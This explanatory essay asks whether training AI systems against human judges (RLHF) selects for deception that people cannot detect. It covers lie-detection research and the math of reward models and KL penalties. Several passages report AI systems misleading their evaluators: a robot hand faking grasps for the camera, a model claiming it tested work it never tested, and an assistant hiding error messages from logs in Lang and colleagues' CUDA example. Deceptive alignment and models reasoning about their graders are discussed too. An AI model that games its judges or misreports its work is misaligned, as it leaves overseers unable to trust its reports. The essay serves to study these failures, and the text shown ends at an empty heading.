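# Whether training AI systems against human judges selects for deception that people cannot detect

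## Training a system against human judges

Training against human judges teaches an AI system a task that is hard to define in code. The judge decides whether each output is good, true or human-made, and training then makes the approved kinds of output more common. Much of the way today's chatbots talk comes from this kind of training. But judges make mistakes, and training also reinforces the outputs they approve by mistake. AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether such training selects for deception in particular, including deception that people cannot detect, or only for whatever pleases the judge.

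In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of agents that "trick the evaluators". The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes, attribute the failure to the single viewpoint, which let the hand appear successful without the fine motor skills that grasping requires.

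The published evidence for the robot hand consists of one animation and a few sentences. It shows that training on human verdicts can produce behaviour that succeeds only by creating a false impression, but not how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about systems that work in language, where the judge reads an answer instead of watching a clip.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

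The method behind the robot hand is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score: the system acts, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the research paper behind the blog post, learned the rule from people's choices instead. Their loop has four steps:

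1. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs, produces some behaviour.
2. A person compares two samples of it. In 2017 these were clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over each pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
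4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher with the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies fresh pairs for people to compare.

The reward model saves human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and for the rest the policy was trained to score well with a statistical model of the judge.

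That model has a simple form. It gives each clip a total score R and takes the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B to be

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered any given comparison at random.

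Random slips of that sort average out over many comparisons, but the camera angle misled the robot hand's raters in the same direction each time. In the data, a consistent mistake looks exactly like a preference. If raters cannot tell a fake grasp from a real one, they will pick each about half the time when comparing the two, and the formula will give both grasps the same score, far above that of a visible miss.

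A reward model can also make mistakes that a human judge would not. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which produced extremely long volleys. Any rater could have seen that this was poor play, but the team was no longer collecting comparisons. More feedback during training fixes this kind of problem, but not the problem with the hand, because raters would make the same mistake in the additional feedback.

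Human judgement was still useful in these experiments. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the backflip trained from human feedback was more elegant than the one this function produced. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. Human judges make mistakes, but the usual alternative is a formula, and formulas have a long record of failing in other ways. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, caught fire repeatedly, and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the course.

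### How much human rating remains in 2026

Developers used the same loop to train language models, with people judging written answers instead of video clips. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. It first trained the model to copy answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of the model's outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning against the reward model.

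Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model uses to grade each answer. Rubrics extend the method to open-ended tasks, but they make it depend heavily on the quality of the grading model.

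In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers (2026), who built open language models together at the research institute Ai2, report that the InstructGPT pipeline was standard through 2023. In 2024, open recipes added verifiable rewards, while closed developers ran many rounds of RLHF. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central in 2025, and in 2026 developers increasingly train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert guessed that some human preference data is probably still used, that synthetic data plays a much bigger part, and that reward models are no longer the main target of the reinforcement learning.

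This account is a well-informed outsider's guess. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Cost favours AI feedback. A fairly small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, and many teams new to the method skip human data altogether. But chat applications now collect preferences from ordinary users, through thumbs-up buttons or by asking which of two answers is better. Some developers train on these responses, and others use them only to compare models.

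Among the large closed developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind confirm that human preferences still play some role. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data among the materials used in later stages of training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) mentions information that users and human trainers "provide or generate", which may or may not include ratings. None of these statements specifies what proportion of the training data consists of human preferences.

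Open developers give more detail. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai combines fixed rules, a reward model that scores outcomes and a generative model that grades answers. It uses this mixture in a training stage meant to make answers correct and also make them come across as empathetic, insightful and close to natural human communication. Because a program can't check empathy the way it checks a sum, the reward for empathy has to come from a person's impression or from a model's estimate of one.

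Direct human ratings probably make up a smaller share of training than they did in 2022, and they probably apply mostly to work that no program can check, which is also where a judge is easiest to mislead. Replacing the human judge with a model does not clearly remove the problem, because a model trained on human preferences may have learned human blind spots too. The extent of this would have to be measured, and it may vary between graders.

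### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

Discussions of AI deception often use the word "indistinguishable", which can mean two different things. An output may be indistinguishable from a human's, which Turing tests measure by having a judge converse with a hidden partner and guess whether it is a person or a machine. A deception may also be indistinguishable from honesty, in that nobody can tell that the output is misleading.

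The robot hand met the standard for undetected deception without seeming human. A model could also write a wholly true gardening column that no reader would attribute to a machine. The two meanings overlap when the reader cares who the author is. Someone who confides in a model online, for example, may falsely believe it is a person because its text seems human, even if the text contains no false statement.

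A system can be trained to win a judge's approval or to imitate humans. An approval objective raises the score that a judge gives the system's outputs, and RLHF is the standard example. An imitation objective brings the outputs closer to the distribution of human outputs, so that the system produces the same range of outputs in the same proportions. The most common form of imitation is training a system to reproduce human-written text word by word. *GLM-5* combines both objectives in a single stage, adding answers by human experts as models of style to training that otherwise relies on rewards.

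One kind of imitation training has a judge in it too. A generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, consists of two networks in competition. The generator produces samples, such as photographs of faces that belong to nobody. The discriminator receives a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Each network trains against the other, so the generator improves by fooling the discriminator and the discriminator improves by catching it. For any sample x, the best possible discriminator reports

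D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generator(x))

where p_real and p_generator are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. When the two distributions match, this comes to one half for every sample, and the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin.

The discriminator classifies samples only by where they came from, not by whether they are good or true, so fooling it is different from what the robot hand did. To fool a perfect discriminator on human writing, a generator would have to make false statements and admit ignorance about as often as people do.

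Real discriminators are imperfect, and a generator can exploit what they overlook. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment with CycleGAN, a pair of such networks trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map has far less detail than a photograph, so the rebuilt photographs should have lost much of the original detail, but they lost very little. The generator had learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern. In one case, black dots on a white roof were reproduced perfectly from a patch of map that looked plain grey to the eye. The requirement to rebuild the photograph rewarded the generator for hiding this pattern, and the discriminator, which checked that the map looked like a map, did not penalize it.

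### Deception, error and indifference to truth

Whether the robot hand "deceived" anyone depends on the definition. Two are needed here, because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Functional deception means causing false beliefs because doing so earned reward, whether or not the system intends it. Hoverflies deceive birds in this sense without needing to know it. They have wasp-like stripes because birds mistook earlier striped flies for wasps and left them alone. Intentional deception means causing a belief that the system itself represents as false, in order to reach a goal. The system must internally represent both how things stand and the different belief that the judge will form, and it must have a purpose that the difference serves.

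Whether an act is functional deception depends on how the system was trained, while whether it is intentional deception depends on what happens inside the system as it produces the output. An act can be both. The robot hand almost certainly involved only functional deception, since its task did not require it to represent the rater's beliefs.

Neither definition has to cover every kind of false output. One exception is honest error, in which the system's processes track the truth but get it wrong in a particular case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another in his essay *On Bullshit*. He argued that a liar must pay attention to the truth to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true and chooses words for their effect. Some of what the bullshitter says may be correct. Fluent text from a language model on a subject about which it has little information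 fits this description well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists among the model's shortcomings an episode in which it said it had tested a piece of work end to end when it had not. A reader with only the false report could not tell which of several explanations was correct. The model may have lost track of which tests it ran and made an honest error. It may end work reports with a line about testing regardless of what happened, which would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Graders during training may have believed such lines and rewarded them, which would make it functional deception. Or the model may have represented the test as not done and written the line to get its work accepted, which would make it intentional deception.

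Researchers cannot distinguish functional from intentional deception by reading outputs alone. To establish functional deception, they have to vary the reward and see whether the behaviour changes in response. Intentional deception requires evidence about what the model represents, which can come from its internal activations, its written reasoning, or a test of whether it gives the right answer when it has no incentive to give a wrong one.

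Today's leading models have some of the abilities needed to deceive intentionally. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tracks what it calls verbalised metagaming, where a model reasons in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do. So models can reason about a grader and can state what they know to be untrue, but this doesn't show that training for approval taught them to combine the two.

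### Selection of deception and selection for deception

The word "selects" is also ambiguous. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated the ambiguity with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size all have the same colour, and the smallest are green. Shaking the tube sends the green balls to the bottom. Sober called this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls' size, not their colour, caused them to fall through.

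The same distinction applies to training. If raters prefer long answers, training on their ratings will make false sentences more common, because longer answers contain more sentences and so more false ones. To test whether the falsehoods themselves affect the rating, one can correct every false sentence in an answer without changing its length. If the rating stays the same, the falsehoods did not raise it, and training selected for length. If the rating drops, because the false version was more reassuring or tidier, the falsehoods had raised it, and training selected partly for them.

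The researchers who trained the robot hand happened to run a rough version of this test. The white lines changed only how well raters could judge depth, not the task itself. OpenAI reported that the lines solved the problem, as one would expect if the reward had depended on the raters' false belief.

Whether training selects for deception depends on what else the policy can produce, and much of the disagreement about RLHF seems to come down to this. The raters rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, including a real grasp. The fake grasp scored higher than a visible miss because it gave the raters a false belief, so training selected for deception over visible failure. But real and fake grasps scored equally, so which of the two the policy settled on depended on which was easier to learn.

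The effect of training depends on how the misleading output looks to the judge compared with the honest one. If it looks worse, training works against deception. If they look equally good, training favours neither, and the policy learns whichever is easier. The worrying case is when the misleading output looks better. For instance, a reader may prefer a confident invention to an admission that nobody knows. Training then favours the deceptive output even when the policy could have been honest.

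### Four claims about the effects of training

"RLHF makes models deceptive" can mean at least four things, and researchers who appear to disagree are sometimes discussing different claims. All four claims concern convincing errors, which are wrong or misleading outputs that the judge accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right.

The composition claim is that training raises the false positive rate, the share of the remaining errors that the judge misses. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this with paid raters in 2024. The rate claim is that errors the judge misses become a larger share of all outputs, including right answers. Some invented figures show how one claim can be true without the other. Each row describes 100 answers from a model, and for simplicity the judge accepts every right answer.

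| | Right | Wrong, judge rejects | Wrong, judge accepts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| The model learns to be right more often | 84 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| The model gets worse at the task | 40 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Rejected answers disappear, nothing else changes | 86 | 0 | 14 | 100% |

For the model that learns to be right more often, the composition claim holds but the rate claim does not. The share of its errors that get past the judge rises from a quarter to half, but it makes so many fewer errors that someone relying on its answers meets 8 convincing ones instead of 10. Only the rate claim holds for the model that gets worse. The judge misses the same share of its errors as before, but more get through because the model makes more of them.

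The last row comes from taking the original model's answers, discarding every one the judge rejects, and drawing new ones until there are 100 that the judge accepts. Both claims now hold, and the false positive rate is at its maximum, but the model has not learned to mislead people. It makes the same errors as before, except that those the judge could detect have been removed. When an experiment finds a higher false positive rate after training, researchers have to rule out this kind of filtering before they can conclude that the model has learned to mislead.

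The skill claim is that training makes the model better at misleading people. A researcher could test this by having the model defend the same 100 wrong answers before and after training. If judges accepted 20 of the defences at first and 35 later, the skill claim would hold for that model and those judges. Filtering cannot explain the change, because the answers are wrong both times.

The transfer claim is that the model goes on to deceive in tasks and settings it was not trained on. For example, a model might learn from raters to write persuasive answers about short stories and then, as a programming agent, tell its user that the tests had passed when it had never run them. Many of the larger fears about RLHF depend on transfer. This claim is also the hardest of the four to infer from the others, since a skill can stay confined to the task in which the model learned it.

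Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. The robot hand result supports at most the claim about rate, because fake grasps went from rare to common. Nobody tested whether the hand had become better at fooling people in general, and it is unclear what that would mean for a robot hand.

### Deception that earns reward and deception that serves a hidden goal

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two ways deception can appear. Training may directly reward deceptive actions because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Or a model may acquire a long-term goal of its own and deceive people now to help it pursue that goal later.

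The second scenario is known as deceptive alignment. The model behaves well in training so that its developers don't notice its goal and change it. During training, its outputs can match those of a model that really has the intended aims, so a better view of the outputs would not help the judge. Deception that earns reward directly requires much less of a model. The robot hand had no plan beyond its next reward. A second camera would have revealed its trick, and white lines were enough to stop it.

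A model can both mislead judges and have a hidden goal, and skill at misleading judges would be useful in pursuing that goal. But showing that raters rewarded a false impression does not show whether the model has long-term goals. A model with such goals might have acquired them in training that involved no human judges.

Larsen thought RLHF actively selects for deception that is rewarded directly. He reasoned that once a system can mislead the human, strategies that do so will earn a lot of reward and prevail over other strategies, even if the system has no explicit model of the human. He also remarked that few people had looked for examples. The weak step is the claim that misleading strategies will prevail. A misleading strategy has to earn more reward than the honest ones available to the same model, and it can only do that when the judge either prefers the false impression or fails to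 notice what is wrong with it.

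## What human judges fail to notice

How strongly training favours deception depends on how often the judge accepts misleading outputs and rejects honest ones. Researchers can measure both error rates, and psychologists have done so for decades in people trying to tell whether someone is lying.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. The judges had no special training and no aids such as a polygraph. They were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only about 47% of the lies, so they believed about 53% of the lies.

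The gap between those two figures reflects a bias towards belief. Judges called about 57% of messages true, although half were lies in most of the studies. Groups of judges who caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (correlation −0.53). Bond and DePaulo attribute this mainly to differences in how suspicious the judges were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. McCornack and Levine found that warning people they might hear lies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

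Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the judges' poor accuracy, even though only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to be accurate. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, researchers rewarded online judges for correct guesses about 200 videos, and the judges still did not do much better than chance.

Bond and DePaulo found that people judged transcripts about as accurately as audio recordings or video with sound, so lacking a face and voice is not much of a handicap when judging written answers. People did worse with silent video. Lies that the speaker had time to prepare were slightly harder to catch. Previous exposure to the same speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%, so a rater who reads hundreds of answers from one model might have some advantage.

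*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined 153 samples and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). *The Source of the Truth Bias* describes an experiment supporting the idea that people believe statements that seem internally consistent. Language models can write competent, consistent prose that is false, so a rater who relied on either cue would probably trust them too much.

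### From judging people to judging AI answers

All these figures come from studies of people judging other people. People who rate AI answers usually choose the better of two answers rather than decide whether the writer is lying, and they can sometimes check whether the content is true.

The 54% accuracy found in lie detection is not a fixed limit on human judgement, and checking content may make a large difference. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news higher by 1.12 standard deviations, whereas the comparable figure for lie detection in Bond and DePaulo's data is about 0.4. They also erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones, the reverse of the bias in lie detection.

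Raters of AI answers may do worse than readers of news, though. Pfänder and Altay point out that false news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news, and that people already have low trust in the news. A chatbot's wrong answers can have the same even tone as its right ones. These studies also used false stories that fact-checkers had already identified, which excludes any falsehood good enough to fool the fact-checkers.

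The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In 2017, raters spent a few seconds on each pair of robot clips, which would not be enough time to judge a long answer. In three of the experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, a decline in the bias was unrelated to how much processing time people had. But time probably matters more for AI answers, because a rater can use it to run a program or look up a reference, whereas extra time to think about a stranger's statement provides no new facts. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that misleading behaviour can emerge from RLHF when raters have limited time.

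### How little rejection removes

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are misleading and that a judge performs at the rates in Bond and DePaulo's data. The judge would sort 1,000 answers as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Misleading | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Of the 602 accepted answers, 53 are misleading. The judge has rejected 351 honest answers to lower the misleading share from 10% to 8.8%. Getting that share below 5% would take six such judges in a row, with independent mistakes, and only about 49 of the original 1,000 answers would pass all six.

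The judge's overall accuracy in this example is about 60%, but the same person would score 54% on an equal mix of lies and truths. The score is higher only because most of the answers are honest, which is why *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends reporting accuracy separately for lies and truths.

Reinforcement learning updates a model many times, so small differences in acceptance can add up. Here the judge accepts 61% of honest answers and 53% of misleading ones. If every honest answer and every misleading answer had exactly those chances, long training would favour honesty, even with a judge this poor.

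But the judges' 53% accuracy is an average over many kinds of lie. If the judge accepts one kind 80% of the time, a policy that produces that kind will outscore one that gives ordinary honest answers. Training can find such a policy by trial and error. So whether the judge reliably prefers some kind of misleading answer matters more for predicting the result of training than the judge's average accuracy does. The lie-detection experiments provide little information about this, because nobody had optimised the lies against the judges.

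### A formal account of what the judge cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when the judge sees only part of what happened. In the paper's model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states s, which includes everything that happens, whether or not anyone sees it. The sequence's true return G(s) is the total reward it would get from a judge who knew all the facts.

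The actual judge sees only observations, O(s), such as a log file. From these the judge forms a belief about which sequences might have occurred, and rates the average return under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return:

G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over the sequences s′ that might lie behind O(s), weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is

The judge then chooses between pairs in the way Christiano and colleagues assumed, with G_obs as the score. Because standard RLHF assumes the judge has seen everything, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, given enough comparisons. Training then optimizes the policy for J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than J, the true average of G.

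The judge can be wrong about a sequence in either direction:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures. Each definition compares the trained policy with a reference policy. In their theorem, the reference policy is truly optimal.

**Deceptive inflation** means that, compared with the reference policy, the trained policy looks better to the judge (a higher J_obs) and the judge overrates it by more (a higher average overestimation error).

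**Overjustification** means that the trained policy does worse work than the reference (a lower J), but the judge underestimates that work less (a lower average underestimation error).

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents have told him to clean the house could sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. It would be overjustification if he kept carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents could see him working, even though this takes longer and they are trying to watch television.

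The theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal for J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity. For every sequence, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, and taking averages over a policy gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The trained policy looks better than the reference policy but is actually worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. This means human judges overestimate the trained policy more, or underestimate it less, than the reference. A policy that looks better and is overestimated more shows deceptive inflation, while a policy that is worse and is underestimated less shows overjustification.

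The theorem does little more than classify the ways training can fail when the policy that looks best to human judges is not the one that is best. It doesn't show how likely that situation is or which failure would result.

A system can deceive a judge without understanding the judge. Emmons told Filan that the definition of deception is functional: it deliberately ignores the agent's internal processes and covers behaviour learned by trial and error. Filan noted that whether a policy counts as deceptive then depends partly on how badly the judge forms beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens the refrigerator door, leading a confused owner to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. He said that training would favour this behaviour only if it earned the robot better ratings.

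An example in the paper's appendix bears on whether training selects for deception or for whatever looks good. A system chooses among outcomes a, b, c and d. The judge cannot tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. With invented values of 10 for a, −100 for b, 6 for c and 4 for d, the judge rates a and b at −45 each, and c and d at 5 each. A system that tries for d has a small risk of ending up with b, so training selects c, which the judge slightly underrates.

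If d is worth 12 instead, c and d both look worth 9 and training still settles on c, but the judge now overrates c by 3. The policy does the same thing in both cases, but it counts as deceptive inflation only in the second. Training selects for behaviour that looks good, and whether that appearance is deceptive depends on what else the judge could mistake the behaviour for. Lang and colleagues conclude that this training does not optimise for misleadingness in itself.

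### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, the false belief does change which policy wins. An AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The judge sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log either way. A failed one leaves an error message under normal logging but nothing when error messages are discarded, so the judge cannot distinguish a hidden failure from a decision to stop.

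The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A visible failure costs 5 points, and a hidden one costs 5 plus a penalty r for the concealment. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that r is 1. Suppose also that a judge who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The judge then rates the silent log at −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure gets −4. The formulas in the paper give these averages:

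| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average return | Average return as the judge rates it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors gets the best ratings even though logging them is the best policy. If the judge found out about each hidden failure, the rating for a hidden failure would fall from −2 to −5, below that of a visible failure, and training would favour logging. The reward for hiding errors therefore depends on the judge's false belief, as the reward for the fake grasp did.

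When CUDA is worth attempting, training favours hiding errors as long as the judge's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the judge must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training favours honesty. If r is 5, the threshold drops to 50%. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data called about 43% of messages lies. They were answering a different question, but the figure suggests that people do not start out as suspicious as this example requires.

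But more suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the judge rates even a visible failure above a silent log. This problem is called overjustification. Whenever CUDA's chance of installing is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

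Lang and colleagues ran an experiment on this example and on a similar one involving NumPy, a Python programming library. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a log with no errors could mean that the installation succeeded or was never attempted. Both used a simulated judge whose choices followed the model exactly. The researchers fitted a reward model to all 28 pairs of distinct sequences and computed the best policy under it.

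In all four settings the researchers tabulated, standard RLHF missed the truly optimal policy in each of ten training runs. A judge who trusted silent logs led the system to skip NumPy, and a sceptical judge led it to print a long log that the judge didn't want. When the researchers varied the judge's suspicion and the penalty for concealment in the CUDA example, the policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results also matched the theory except in four cases.

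These results confirm that the algebra describes the algorithm. No person rated anything, and the trained system was a toy with a few states, so the results are not evidence about how suspicious real raters are or how often a language model has the chance to hide something.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes deterministic observations: the same events always give the judge the same view. But raters who skim a long log will notice different lines on different days. When observations vary at random, the proof that standard RLHF learns G_obs no longer works, because averaging the judge's choice probabilities is not the same as averaging the returns behind them. Training is then no longer guaranteed to select for the best-looking policy. The identity still holds, so any policy that looks better than the reference on average but is worse must still show one of the two failures.

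The model also omits an important feature of chatbots, which is that they can influence the judge by reporting on their own work. It assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that make such reports. A coding agent that writes the summary its user reads can mislead the user through that summary, which the installer could not do.

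Another assumption is that the judge always forms the same belief from a given log, even if that belief is unreasonable. Real raters might discover a hidden error and become more suspicious, which could push them past the threshold in the CUDA example, but they would need information from outside the log to discover it. One proposed remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into the learning algorithm, though this requires knowing them.

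Lang and colleagues also assume that judges compute expected returns and choose between them according to the standard formula. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they consider it a generous assumption and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Changing how the judge rates outcomes would not always help. In another of their examples, no way of rating what the judge sees makes training select the best action. That action usually leads to an outcome that looks identical to a worse action's outcome, but it occasionally leads to a third outcome that the judge can recognise. If the judge rates the third outcome lower, training selects the worse action, which never leads to it. If the judge rates it higher, training selects an action that leads straight to it.

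Finally, the judge does not know the policy. If the judge knew it exactly and reasoned ideally, J_obs would equal J. For example, if CUDA installs half the time and the assistant always hides its errors, a judge who knew this policy would know that a silent log meant a failed installation and would rate it −5 instead of −2. The policy's average rating would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3, below the 3.5 for logging errors.

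The general reason is a basic rule of probability. If the judge's estimate for each observation is the correct average return given that observation, the average of those estimates over all observations is the policy's true average return. The judge may still overrate some runs and underrate others, but these errors cancel. The judge could even be right on average without the logs, by rating every run of the error-hiding policy at 3.

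Knowing a policy in this sense means knowing how the system behaves in every situation, which nobody can work out for a large neural network. The policy also changes throughout training, so the same silent log would deserve different ratings at different times, while a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons would keep giving the old ratings. People are also not ideal reasoners. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024) links poor lie detection to underusing statistical information, which this kind of judge would depend on most.

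## What optimising for approval makes more common

If the rewards stay fixed and the optimisation works perfectly, a short formula gives the share of each kind of answer after training for approval.

### From rewards to probabilities

Training on reward alone would ruin a language model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and the model's text would lose its variety and fluency. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the starting policy, so that training maximises

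average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of log(new probability / old probability), and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets the penalty for moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. That is only possible if the reward r(y) of each output y, minus the cost of having made y more likely, comes to the same number c:

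r(y) − β log(new(y) / old(y)) = c

If one output had a higher value than the rest, moving probability to it would help. Rearranging gives

new(y) = old(y) × exp((r(y) − c) / β)

Since c is the same for every output, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β). The value of c makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) contains a full derivation, including a proof that no other policy does as well.

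The number c is also the break-even reward. Training makes outputs that score above c more common and those that score below it rarer. As β shrinks, c rises from the starting policy's average reward towards the highest reward available.

### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are 60% correct, 30% obviously wrong and 10% convincingly wrong. "Convincing" here describes a kind of wrong answer that the judge approves most of the time. The reward is the chance that the judge approves, which depends on what the judge can see, like the observation return of Lang and colleagues. The first judge approves 0.9 of correct answers, 0.1 of obvious errors and 0.6 of convincing errors. With β = 0.2, the formula gives these weights:

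- correct: 0.6 × exp(4.5) = 54.0
- obvious error: 0.3 × exp(0.5) = 0.49
- convincing error: 0.1 × exp(3) = 2.01

Dividing each by their sum gives the first trained policy in the table below. The other three come from a second judge, who approves 70% of correct answers, 10% of obvious errors and 90% of convincing errors.

| | Correct | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Convincing errors as a share of all errors |
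|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| First judge, β = 0.2 | 95.6% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 80% |
| Second judge, β = 0.36 | 72% | 7% | 21% | 75% |
| Second judge, β = 0.2 | 68% | 2% | 31% | 95% |
| Second judge, β = 0.1 | 45% | under 0.1% | 55% | over 99% |

Training against the first judge raises accuracy and cuts convincing errors by almost two thirds, as its developers want. But the share of errors that are convincing rises from a quarter to four fifths. So the composition claim holds even though the model has become much safer to rely on.

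The composition claim requires only that the judge reject obvious errors more often than convincing ones, as any useful judge does. Training then multiplies the ratio of convincing to obvious errors by exp((r_convincing − r_obvious)/β), which is about 12 for the first judge. The reward for correct answers does not affect this factor.

The rate claim depends on how convincing errors score against the alternatives. For the first judge, the break-even reward is about 0.81, well above the 0.6 that convincing errors receive. For the second judge, it is about 0.68 at β = 0.2, so correct answers, at 0.7, still become slightly more common. At β = 0.1 it reaches 0.73, and correct answers start to lose share to convincing errors. Average approval rises throughout, from 0.54 before training to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.81, so a developer who watched only the approval scores would not see accuracy start to fall.

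Convincing errors can also become more common at first when correct answers score higher than they do. If the first judge approved 0.8 of correct answers instead of 0.6, the share of convincing errors would rise from 10% to 11% at β = 0.5, because they would displace obvious errors. Stronger optimisation would then cut that share to 6% at β = 0.1.

### Covariance with reward

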